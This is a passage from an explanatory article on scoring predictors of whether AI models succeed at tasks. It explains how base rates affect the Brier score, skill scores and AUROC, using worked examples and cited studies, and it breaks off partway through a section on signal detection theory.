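# Base rates and pooled versus per-task scoring of AI success predictors

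## What is a success predictor, and how is it scored?

A success predictor is anything that assigns a probability, or just a score, to a particular AI model succeeding at a particular task. The model might be a chatbot answering a mathematics question, or a coding agent, which is a language model wrapped in software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The task has a checkable result, so every attempt ends as a success or a failure. People build such predictors because a model's average score is a poor guide to whether it will solve any one problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that averaged 79.8% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Using that average as the prediction would give the easiest and hardest problems in the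 set the same chance of success.

The builder of a predictor scores it by comparing its predictions with what happened. The usual scores depend on the attempts in the test set as well as on the predictor, in particular on how often the evaluated model succeeds and how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

### The main kinds of predictor

An assessor is a separate model that learns from another model's record of successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues trained one on 19 features of each question. Eighteen rate the question's demands, such as the level of quantitative reasoning it requires, and one rates how hard the answer is to guess. They suggest using assessors to route each question to a suitable model, or to reject a question in advance where failure would have serious consequences. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for assessors, includes 492 baseline pairings of a language model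 with an assessor that uses only the text of the question.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, take their assessor from educational testing. Each agent has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty β, and the probability of success is σ(θ − β), where σ is the logistic function. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. They estimate β for a new task from materials such as its problem statement, reference solution and tests. A benchmark designer can then judge a draft task's difficulty without paying for agent runs. One evaluation on a popular coding benchmark costs $350 to $500.

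A simpler predictor is stated confidence, which is the model's answer when asked how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for this estimate before each of 1,140 short Python tasks and after every tool call on longer tasks. They wanted to know whether a model can tell when not to act. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had twelve models rate their own answers from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other dimensions. Ratings of effort and ability mostly predicted correctness at least as well as confidence did.

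A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any output. They used these probes to route questions among several models, and matched the best single model on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, at up to 70% lower cost.

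A monitor reads a run in progress and estimates how it will end, so that an operator can stop a bad run early. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) combines such a monitor with a fresh attempt that replaces the abandoned run. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested monitors that see only the first part of a coding agent's transcript, most often the first 20,000 tokens (word fragments). Predictors can also assess finished runs. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, showed models the final screenshot of a computer-use agent's work and collected a probability that the agent had finished the job.

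A predictor's timing limits what it can detect. An assessor, or a probe on the prompt, produces its score before the attempt starts, so if the model tries the same task ten times, all ten attempts get the same score. Such a predictor is a difficulty-only predictor. The confidence a model states in advance may vary between samples, but that variation carries no information about a run that has not begun. A monitor's input differs from run to run, so it could in principle distinguish between attempts at the same task.

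### Models, tasks and attempts

The data for any of these evaluations fit in one table, where each row is one attempt by one model at one task. Here are six invented rows, with two models and two tasks.

| Model | Task | Attempt | Predicted probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | first | 0.7 | success |
| X | 1 | second | 0.7 | failure |
| X | 2 | first | 0.4 | success |
| X | 2 | second | 0.3 | failure |
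| Y | 1 | first | 0.9 | success |
| Y | 2 | first | 0.2 | failure |

The base rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Three of the six attempts succeed here, so the base rate is 0.5. An analyst can split the table by model, by task, or by both. A group is any set of rows that the analyst scores together because they have something in common.

"Per task" has two meanings in this literature. Srinivasan and colleagues use "task" to mean a single repository issue (a bug report or a request for a code change), which an agent may attempt many times. Zhou and colleagues use it to mean a set of up to 500 different problems and count 63 such sets, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues count 38 in much the same way. So a per-task score may compare repeated attempts at one problem, or attempts at many problems from one benchmark.

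From here on, a task is one problem, and a benchmark is a collection of problems. Any group of rows with S successes and F failures has a base rate of S / (S + F) and contains S × F success-failure pairs, whether the group is a task or a benchmark. The interpretation differs, because a benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones.

Many data sets contain no repeated attempts. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, describes one attempt per problem as the standard design. Even where repeats exist, analysts may discard them. Ge and colleagues had several attempts per task on one of their benchmarks but reduced them to a single majority outcome for their main analysis. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) sought out repeats for *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. Their largest collection holds 80,036 runs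 by three models on 3,591 tasks, and another has two models attempting the same 500 tasks ten times each.

Repeated attempts are useful only on a mixed-outcome task, one where the same model has at least one success and at least one failure. How many tasks qualify depends partly on how many attempts were collected per task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues note that if a model solves a task with probability q and makes r independent attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For a task with q = 0.9, this is 0.18 after two attempts and about 0.65 after ten.

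### The scores

Write p for the predicted probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between them over N attempts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. In the table, the squared differences are 0.09, 0.49, 0.36, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04. They add up to 1.08, so the Brier score is 1.08 / 6 = 0.18. A forecast of 0.5 for every attempt would have scored 0.25. A skill score expresses this kind of comparison as one minus the ratio of the predictor's Brier score to that of a simple reference forecast.

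AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name refers to a plot, but the definition needs none. Take every success-failure pair, meaning one successful and one failed attempt, and count how often the success has the higher score, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = (pairs with the success scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (S × F)

The table has 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs. The success at 0.9 outscores all three failures. The success at 0.7 outscores two and ties with the third, and the success at 0.4 outscores two and loses to one. Counting the tie as half, the total is 7.5 out of 9, or 0.83. *STEP* (2026), a paper on predicting whether a model's answer is correct, defines AUROC equivalently as the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

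Pooled AUROC counts all nine pairs. Within-task AUROC counts only the pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. Two pairs qualify here, both from model X. The predictor ties on the task 1 pair and orders the task 2 pair correctly, so the within-task AUROC is 1.5 out of 2, or 0.75.

Precision and recall need a cut-off. Every attempt with a score at or above it counts as a forecast success.

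Precision = forecast successes that do succeed / all forecast successes

Recall = forecast successes that do succeed / all successes

At a cut-off of 0.4, the predictor forecasts four successes and three of them happen, so precision is 0.75. No success falls below the cut-off, so recall is 1. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 leaves one forecast success, which is correct, so precision rises to 1 and recall drops to 1/3. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. In the table, recall rises in three equal steps, at precisions of 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the area is the average of these precisions, about 0.81.

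### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two different measures of how good a predictor is. A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the attempts with a prediction of 0.7 succeed. It discriminates well if successes get higher scores than failures, whatever the scores are. Zhou and colleagues measure discrimination with AUROC and calibration with expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed success across ten bins of predictions.

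Halving every prediction in the table leaves the order of the attempts unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.83. But the Brier score worsens from 0.18 to 0.253, slightly worse than forecasting 0.5 every time. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports the same effect on real agents, where recalibrating the predictions can leave ranking measures nearly unchanged while the probabilities contain large errors.

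The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination, though Sumyk and Kosovan present it as a measure of calibration. The constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on the six attempts because it matches their base rate exactly, but it scores worse than the original predictions because it doesn't separate successes from failures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues split the score into a calibration part and a discrimination part.

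When language models judged their own chances on the short Python tasks, every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, yet most had an AUROC above 0.5. In a second experiment, they offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It became no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, so AUROC alone would not have shown the improvement.

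### Which outcome counts as positive

Success is the positive class here, as it is for Srinivasan and colleagues. Much work on monitors, including the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, predicts failure instead. Either choice gives the same AUROC if the score is reversed along with the label. For example, suppose a predictor gives a 0.9 chance of success to a task that succeeds and 0.2 to one that fails. As forecasts of failure, these scores become 0.1 and 0.8, so the pair is still ranked correctly. Reversing only the score or only the label turns an AUROC of 0.83 into 0.17. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore flip the sign of the effort ratings, because a model that reports more effort is less likely to be right.

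The Brier score also stays the same when both forecasts and outcomes are reversed, because (1 − p) − (1 − y) has the same square as p − y, but precision and recall can change. In the table, a cut-off of 0.8 gave a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3 for successes. The same cut-off gives five forecasts of failure, three of them correct, so precision for failures is 0.6 and recall is 1. *STEP* therefore reports the area under the precision-recall curve twice, once with correct answers as the positive class and once with errors.

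### Two Django tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 human-checked software tasks, each based on a real issue from an open-source Python project. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two of them, both from the web framework Django, to illustrate what a predictor's score can hide. The same agent, running the same model, attempted each task ten times.

| Task | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
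|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| django-10973 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The first task comes from *Set default FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSION to 0o644*, in which Arshinov explained that Django could give an uploaded file different access permissions depending on its size. The fix was a new default setting. The second very probably comes from *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, in which Bowring asked to change how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL's command-line client. Django's developers filed both tickets under "Cleanup/optimization", so the category can't be used to predict that the agent would nearly always succeed at one task and nearly always fail at the other.

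A difficulty-only predictor might assign 0.9 to all ten attempts at django-10914 and 0.1 to all ten at django-10973. These scores are very useful for deciding which of the two tasks to give the agent. But someone deciding whether to stop a run of django-10914 would learn nothing specific to that run, because the one attempt that fails gets the same 0.9 as the nine that succeed.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) lists three possible sources of a high AUROC for coding agents: the difficulty of the issue, the ability of the model, and the run itself. This predictor can draw only on the difficulty of the issue. On the same twenty predictions, it looks strong by some of the scores above and no better than chance by others.

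## How does a model's success rate set the scale of the Brier score?

On the twenty Django attempts, forecasting 0.9 for one task and 0.1 for the other gives a Brier score of 0.09. This is a strong result, because the best constant forecast on those attempts scores 0.25. The predictor also scores 0.09 on the ten attempts at django-10914 alone, but anyone who knew that task's success rate could have made the same constant forecast of 0.9. A Brier score of 0.09 can therefore reflect a lot of information or very little, depending on how often the attempts succeed.

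### The no-skill score

Write b for the base rate, and suppose someone forecasts the same probability c for every attempt. A share b of the attempts succeed, each with a squared error of (1 − c)², and a share 1 − b fail, each with a squared error of c². The Brier score is then

b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c² = (c − b)² + b(1 − b)

The term (c − b)² is zero when c equals b, so the best constant forecast is the base rate, which scores b(1 − b). This is the no-skill score, which a forecaster can reach by knowing only the model's average success rate.

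| Success rate | Always forecasting the success rate | Always forecasting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.018 |

In weather forecasting, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns in its guide that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill. For a strong AI model, the rare event is failure. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that if two models always state the same confidence, and it is above 0.5, the more accurate model gets the better Brier score. The right-hand column illustrates this.

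An informative predictor might score 0.15 on a model with a 50% success rate, while a constant forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0475 on a model that succeeds 95% of the time. The constant forecast ranks far ahead by raw Brier score, even though it gives every attempt the same probability.

Differences in benchmark difficulty cause the same problem. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the language model Qwen3-14B and tested it on several sets of factual questions. The probe's Brier score was 0.081 on TriviaQA, where the model got 72.9% of its answers right, and 0.076 on SimpleQA, where the model got 6.6% right. The probe therefore did slightly better on SimpleQA by raw Brier score, but its AUROC was much lower there, at 0.704 compared with 0.948 on TriviaQA.

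Raw scores can still fairly compare two predictors on the same attempts. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) say that scores should be compared directly only when the forecasts cover exactly the same set of situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, one of which is the no-skill score. Suppose the informative predictor above used only two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.3, over 200 attempts.

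| Forecast | Attempts | Successes | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let p_k be the forecast in bin k, q_k the observed success rate there, and w_k the bin's share of all attempts. Inside a bin the forecast is constant, so the algebra for a constant forecast applies again and the mean squared error is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). Averaged over the bins, q_k(1 − q_k) equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of the bins' success rates. This gives

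Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − b)² + b(1 − b)

The terms are, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so a lower value is better in spite of the name. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates lie from the overall rate, and a higher value is better. In the example:

- Reliability is (0.7 − 0.85)² = 0.0225, the same in both bins.
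- Resolution is (0.85 − 0.5)² = 0.1225, also the same in both.
- Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The Brier score is 0.0225 − 0.1225 + 0.25 = 0.15. Changing the forecasts to 0.85 and 0.15 would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.1275.

The base rate b alone determines uncertainty, and it also limits resolution to at most b(1 − b). For a model with a 95% success rate, even a perfect predictor has a resolution of only 0.0475, less than half of what this mediocre predictor achieves at 50%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave uncertainty out of their results, but the base rate still limits resolution.

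In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) graded 10,705 answers from a small language model, of which 81% were correct. A constant forecast at the base rate had a Brier score of 0.16. Their probe had the same score despite an AUROC of 0.88, because its reliability term of 0.07 cancelled its resolution term of 0.064. The model's own stated confidence scored about the same with an AUROC of 0.57, since both terms were close to zero. They then recalibrated every method by fitting a curve from raw scores to probabilities. The probe's Brier score fell to 0.09, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.15.

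The identity is exact only when all forecasts in a bin are equal. Most predictors produce a continuous range of values, so analysts group the forecasts, often into ten bins of equal width, and use each bin's mean as p_k. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that the three terms then omit differences within a bin. For example, if attempts with forecasts near 0.69 succeed more often than those near 0.61, resolution does not capture the predictor's ability to distinguish them. Xi and colleagues put the discrepancy at 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, but some of their own figures show a larger one. For Qwen3-14B on the NQ-open benchmark, the terms add up to 0.433 and the Brier score is 0.416.

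### The skill score against the overall success rate

With the overall success rate as the reference forecast, the skill score is

Skill score = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

With exact bins, this skill score equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. The constant forecast for the 95% model gets 1 − 0.0475/0.0475 = 0, and the informative predictor for the 50% model gets 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4, so the informative predictor now correctly ranks higher. The ranking of the two datasets also reverses for the probe of Xi and colleagues. Its no-skill scores are 0.197 on TriviaQA and 0.061 on SimpleQA, which makes its skill about 0.59 and −0.25 respectively. On SimpleQA, forecasting the model's low success rate every time would have scored better than the probe.

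Xi and colleagues warn, alongside their table of Murphy's terms, that uncertainty is comparable only within one model and dataset. It can differ even there. On EntityQuestions, another of their benchmarks, uncertainty for Qwen3-14B is 0.196 for the probe and 0.207 for stated confidence, because about a tenth of the answers had no usable stated confidence and were excluded. When the label is a model's own success, the base rate depends on the model. Ordinary forecasting comparisons avoid this problem because every model predicts the same labels. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, those labels are balanced, so uncertainty is 0.25 for every model.

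### Small samples and the choice of reference

Skill scores become erratic when failures are few. Suppose a predictor gives 0.6 to one of 20 attempts and 0.95 to the other 19, and only one attempt fails. If the failure is the attempt at 0.6, the Brier score is 0.020 and the skill score is 0.57. If it is one of the others, the Brier score is 0.055 and the skill score is −0.17. The predictor therefore looks impressive or useless depending on which attempt failed. With no failures, the skill score would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. In *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino ran simulations with synthetic forecasts and found that establishing skill for infrequent events takes a few hundred forecast–outcome pairs. For a model with a 95% success rate, 300 attempts contain about 15 failures.

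Skill scores are also systematically biased. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally accurate forecasters of a numerical quantity, with normally distributed errors. The skill of one relative to the other should average zero, but over N forecasts it averages 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. His simulations show a bias in the Brier skill score as well. He prefers the difference between the two Brier scores, which is unbiased. The difference works well for comparing two predictors on the same attempts, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing across models, because a predictor can improve on a no-skill score of 0.0475 by at most 0.0475.

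The skill score also depends on where the reference rate comes from. A rate calculated from the test attempts uses outcomes that a forecaster would not have known in advance. A rate c from earlier attempts may differ from the test rate b, and a constant forecast of c has a Brier score of (c − b)² + b(1 − b). Suppose the model succeeded in 85% of earlier attempts and 95% of test attempts. The reference forecast of 0.85 scores 0.0575, so a predictor with a Brier score of 0.05 has a skill of 0.13. Against the test rate, which scores 0.0475, the same predictor has a skill of −0.05. A reference that used a separate rate for each task or each model would usually be even harder to beat.

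Another objection is that dividing by b(1 − b) may stop the score from rewarding honest forecasts. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes an attempt has probability q of success and reports c, their expected score is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at c = q. Dividing by a number fixed in advance would not change this, but b(1 − b) depends on the outcomes being forecast.

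If two independent attempts each have a 0.9 chance of success, the skill score is defined only when one succeeds and the other fails. The best common forecast is then 0.5, so a forecaster who cares only about the skill score should report 0.5 instead of 0.9. With ten such attempts, the best report is about 0.87. Gneiting and Raftery say that skill scores are generally improper, though the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Murphy found the Brier version approximately strictly proper from about 100 forecasts upwards. The problem is therefore minor for a large test set, but it matters if someone averages skill scores over many small groups.

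A skill score of 1 may be impossible. If a model solves a task 70% of the time, the best possible forecast before an attempt is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the forecast with the success rate over k repeated attempts, so a forecast of 0.7 can approach a perfect score. Because k attempts give only an estimate of that rate, the paper subtracts a correction for the noise. For a given model and dataset, the correction is the same for every method, so it doesn't change their ranking.

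### Fixed references

Some benchmarks compare every model with the same reference. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models and had them state their confidence in each answer. The reference is a respondent who guesses at random and states 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this.

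A fixed reference is stable, and dividing the Brier score by it keeps the score proper but doesn't correct for the success rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105.

| | Success rate | Brier score | Skill against 0.1875 | Skill against own success rate |
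|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Gemini and the volunteer are nearly level when measured against the fixed reference. The volunteer is well ahead when each is measured against their own success rate, because Gemini could have scored 0.143 by stating its success rate, 82.7%, every time. The fixed reference works for judging answers and confidence together, but if the question is only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a respondent gets credit just for being right more often.

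### Matching success rates

Yang and colleagues try to remove the effect of accuracy before computing any score. One of their methods keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another reweights the stronger model's answers until its weighted success rate equals the weaker model's. For example, lowering a model's success rate from 90% to 60% requires a weight of 2/3 for each correct answer and 4 for each wrong answer.

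Across five benchmarks, controlling for accuracy reversed the raw ranking in 0% to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, and in up to 65% of comparisons between thinking and non-thinking modes, depending on the setting. The 65% figure comes from a method in which both models rate the same pool of answers.

These reversals are good evidence that raw scores mix accuracy with the quality of the confidence, but weaker evidence about which model is better calibrated, because reweighting can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 0.6. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. After reweighting to a 60% success rate, the stronger model has a worse Brier score (0.33) than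 the weaker one (0.24). Without reweighting, the skill score against each model's own success rate is 0 for both.

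## Does AUROC change when the evaluated model gets better?

The skill score corrects the Brier score for the base rate b by dividing by b(1 − b). AUROC needs no such correction when an analyst changes only the mix of successes and failures drawn from one model's attempts, because the proportion of successes cancels out. But AUROC can change when a better model replaces a weaker one, because the better model's failures differ from the weaker model's.

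### Resampling successes and failures

On the six invented attempts by models X and Y, the predictor got 7.5 of the nine success-failure pairs right, an AUROC of 0.83. If we add three more copies of each success, there are 12 successes and three failures, and the base rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Each original pair appears four times, so the predictor gets 30 of 36 pairs right, and AUROC is still 0.83.

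AUROC compares the score of a randomly chosen success with that of a randomly chosen failure. It depends on how scores are distributed within each group, not on how many attempts each group contains. Drawing more successes at random, or discarding some failures at random, therefore leaves AUROC unchanged apart from sampling error.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, defend AUROC on these grounds against critics who call it misleading when an event is rare. AUROC is meant to measure discrimination, and the rarity of an event doesn't interfere with that. They add that no AUROC value can establish that a predictor is useful for decisions.

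The same property helps with yes-or-no predictions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and separately asked whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its claims about its own knowledge matched the outcome 90.7% of the time, the highest of the three proprietary models. But it would have reached 92.7% by saying yes to every question. The paper's figures imply that it said yes for about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Resampling does not change those two percentages, and Gemini ranked last of the three on a measure built from them.

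### A better model on the same tasks

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. A first model solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the predictor outputs exactly these probabilities. In ten attempts at each kind of task, the model would typically have 9, 5 and 1 successes and 1, 5 and 9 failures. That is 15 of each, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 success-failure pairs.

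- Successes on easy tasks outscore failures on medium and hard tasks in 9 × 14 = 126 pairs.
- Successes on medium tasks outscore failures on hard tasks in 5 × 9 = 45 pairs.
- Both attempts are at the same kind of task in 9 + 25 + 9 = 43 pairs. These are ties and count for 21.5.

The total is 192.5 out of 225, an AUROC of 0.86.

We can represent a better model by multiplying the original odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 9 on every task, and a still better one by multiplying them by 81. In the ability-and-difficulty model that Ge and colleagues use, each ninefold increase adds about 2.2 to the ability θ and leaves the difficulties unchanged. The predictor again knows every probability exactly.

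| Model | Easy, medium, hard | Base rate | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.143 | 0.43 |
| Second (odds × 9) | 0.988, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.117 | 0.28 |
| Third (odds × 81) | 0.999, 0.988, 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.034 | 0.05 |

Resampling the first model's attempts until 96% were successes would have left AUROC at 0.86. The third model also succeeds on 96% of attempts, but its AUROC is 0.80 because the score distributions of successes and failures have changed. Hard tasks account for 88% of the third model's failures, up from 60% for the first model. This change alone would raise AUROC, because a larger share of failures now ranks at the bottom. But hard tasks also account for 31% of the third model's successes, up from 7%. As a result, both attempts are at hard tasks in 27% of the third model's success-failure pairs,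 compared with 4% of the first model's, and the predictor gives both attempts in such a pair the same score.

As the evaluated model gets better, the predictor's Brier score improves fourfold, its skill score falls almost to zero, and its AUROC declines mildly, even though its forecasts are always the best anyone could make before the attempt. If the odds of success kept rising, AUROC would level off at about 0.79 while the skill score went to zero. The ranking stays informative because most of the few remaining failures are still on hard tasks. The skill score disappears because forecasts between 0.9 and 1 have barely lower squared error than always forecasting the overall success rate.

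AUROC doesn't have to fall when a model improves. If the first model's success rate had improved only on medium tasks, from 0.5 to 0.9, its base rate would be 0.63 and the AUROC would rise to 0.88. AUROC can also rise when a model gets worse in a predictable way. If the first model had instead stopped solving hard tasks altogether, its base rate would drop to 0.47 and the AUROC would rise to 0.90.

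If every task were equally hard, even a predictor that gave the true success probability for each task would have an AUROC of 0.5. If that probability were 0.8, for example, every attempt would get a score of 0.8, so every pair of a success and a failure would tie. An AUROC of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the predictor's scores are uninformative or that the tasks don't differ in difficulty. An equally informative predictor gets a higher AUROC on a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty.

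### Comparing AUROC between models

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) raised this objection for image classifiers in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They argue that each classifier makes its own mistakes, so detecting one classifier's mistakes is a different problem from detecting another's. They conclude that AUROCs for error detection are not comparable between models. They accept the comparison for detecting images from a foreign data set, because the labels are then the same for every model.

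*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that a developer who changes a model to improve its uncertainty estimates can raise its AUROC by making it less accurate, as with the model that gave up on hard tasks. The paper instead recommends plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered, which assesses the predictions and the uncertainty estimates together. This removes the incentive to reduce accuracy, but a more accurate model then gets a better score even when its confidence is no more informative.

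Ashukha and colleagues' rule is strict. AUROC still describes how well a predictor ranks one model's attempts, which a user choosing a model may want to know. But comparing AUROCs across models can't show that one predictor, or one model's self-assessment, is more skilful than another unless the two ranking problems are similarly difficult.

There is little evidence on whether better models tend to have lower AUROCs. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on trivia questions, measuring confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to the words of its answer. The least accurate model, at 48%, had the highest AUROC (0.85), and the most accurate, at 63%, had the lowest (0.76). An earlier version of the paper reported that the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence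 was. But the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mainly because it didn't recognise them inside longer sentences. Better grading raised Mistral's accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. The correlation between the two rankings weakened from −1 to −0.80 on that benchmark and was zero on a second one. Four models are also too few to establish a trend.

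### Few failures make AUROC imprecise

A strong model creates a second difficulty, which is that AUROC becomes hard to measure. For each failure, work out the share of successes that outscore it, and call the variance of those shares V_F. For each success, work out the share of failures that it outscores, and call the variance V_S. With S successes and F failures, the standard error of AUROC is approximately

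√(V_S/S + V_F/F)

The second term dominates when failures are few, however many successes there are.

For the first model in the example, a failure on a hard task scores below 97% of the successes, counting ties as half. The figure is 77% for a failure on a medium task and 30% for one on an easy task. Weighted by how often each kind of failure occurs, these shares have a variance of 0.0306. V_S has the same value because the example is symmetrical. We can now compare two sets of 1,000 attempts that have different numbers of successes and failures but the same score distribution for each outcome.

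| Success rate | Successes | Failures | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0.011 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| 98% | 980 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.78 to 0.93 |

The standard error is 3.6 times as large at 98%. With an error that large, the difference between the first and third models in the example (0.86 and 0.80) would be hard to detect. Reducing the error back to 0.011 would take about 12,800 attempts. The calculation assumes independent attempts. If the 20 failures came from five tasks that the model attempted repeatedly, the real uncertainty would usually be larger.

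Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 patients, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the AUROC was 0.91 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.93), which agrees with the balanced case.

At the other extreme, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations. GPT-6 Sol got one wrong. An AUROC for its confidence would be the share of the 171 correct answers that had higher confidence than that single error. Even that answer may not be wrong, because the answer key it was marked against is more than a decade old and may no longer reflect current practice. As models approach a perfect score, grading mistakes make up a growing share of the recorded failures, so AUROC increasingly measures whether the predictor can anticipate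 those mistakes.

The same study included 52 harder cases in which the model chose among up to 18 diagnoses. GPT-6 Sol got 12 wrong and had an AUROC of 0.872. GPT-6 Luna, a model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text, got 19 wrong and had an AUROC of 0.876. With so few errors, the 0.004 difference in AUROC is not meaningful.

### A correction from psychology

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking, have long faced the same problem. They want to compare how well people judge their own answers, but people who are better at the task also tend to look better at judging themselves. The usual correction is a measure called meta-d', which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends for language models.

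The method requires a model to choose between two answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, and then rate its confidence. Psychologists call the choice the type-1 task and the confidence rating the type-2 task. Type-2 AUROC is the ordinary AUROC with the model's own confidence as the success predictor.

The quantity d' measures performance on the type-1 task:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

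The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of about 2.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which models each sentence as producing some amount of internal evidence, x. For negative sentences, x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and for positive sentences it follows the same distribution shifted up by d'. The model answers "positive" whenever x is above some criterion. Its answer is nearly a guess when x is close to the criterion and becomes more likely to be right as x gets farther away, so an ideal observer bases its confidence on that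 distance.

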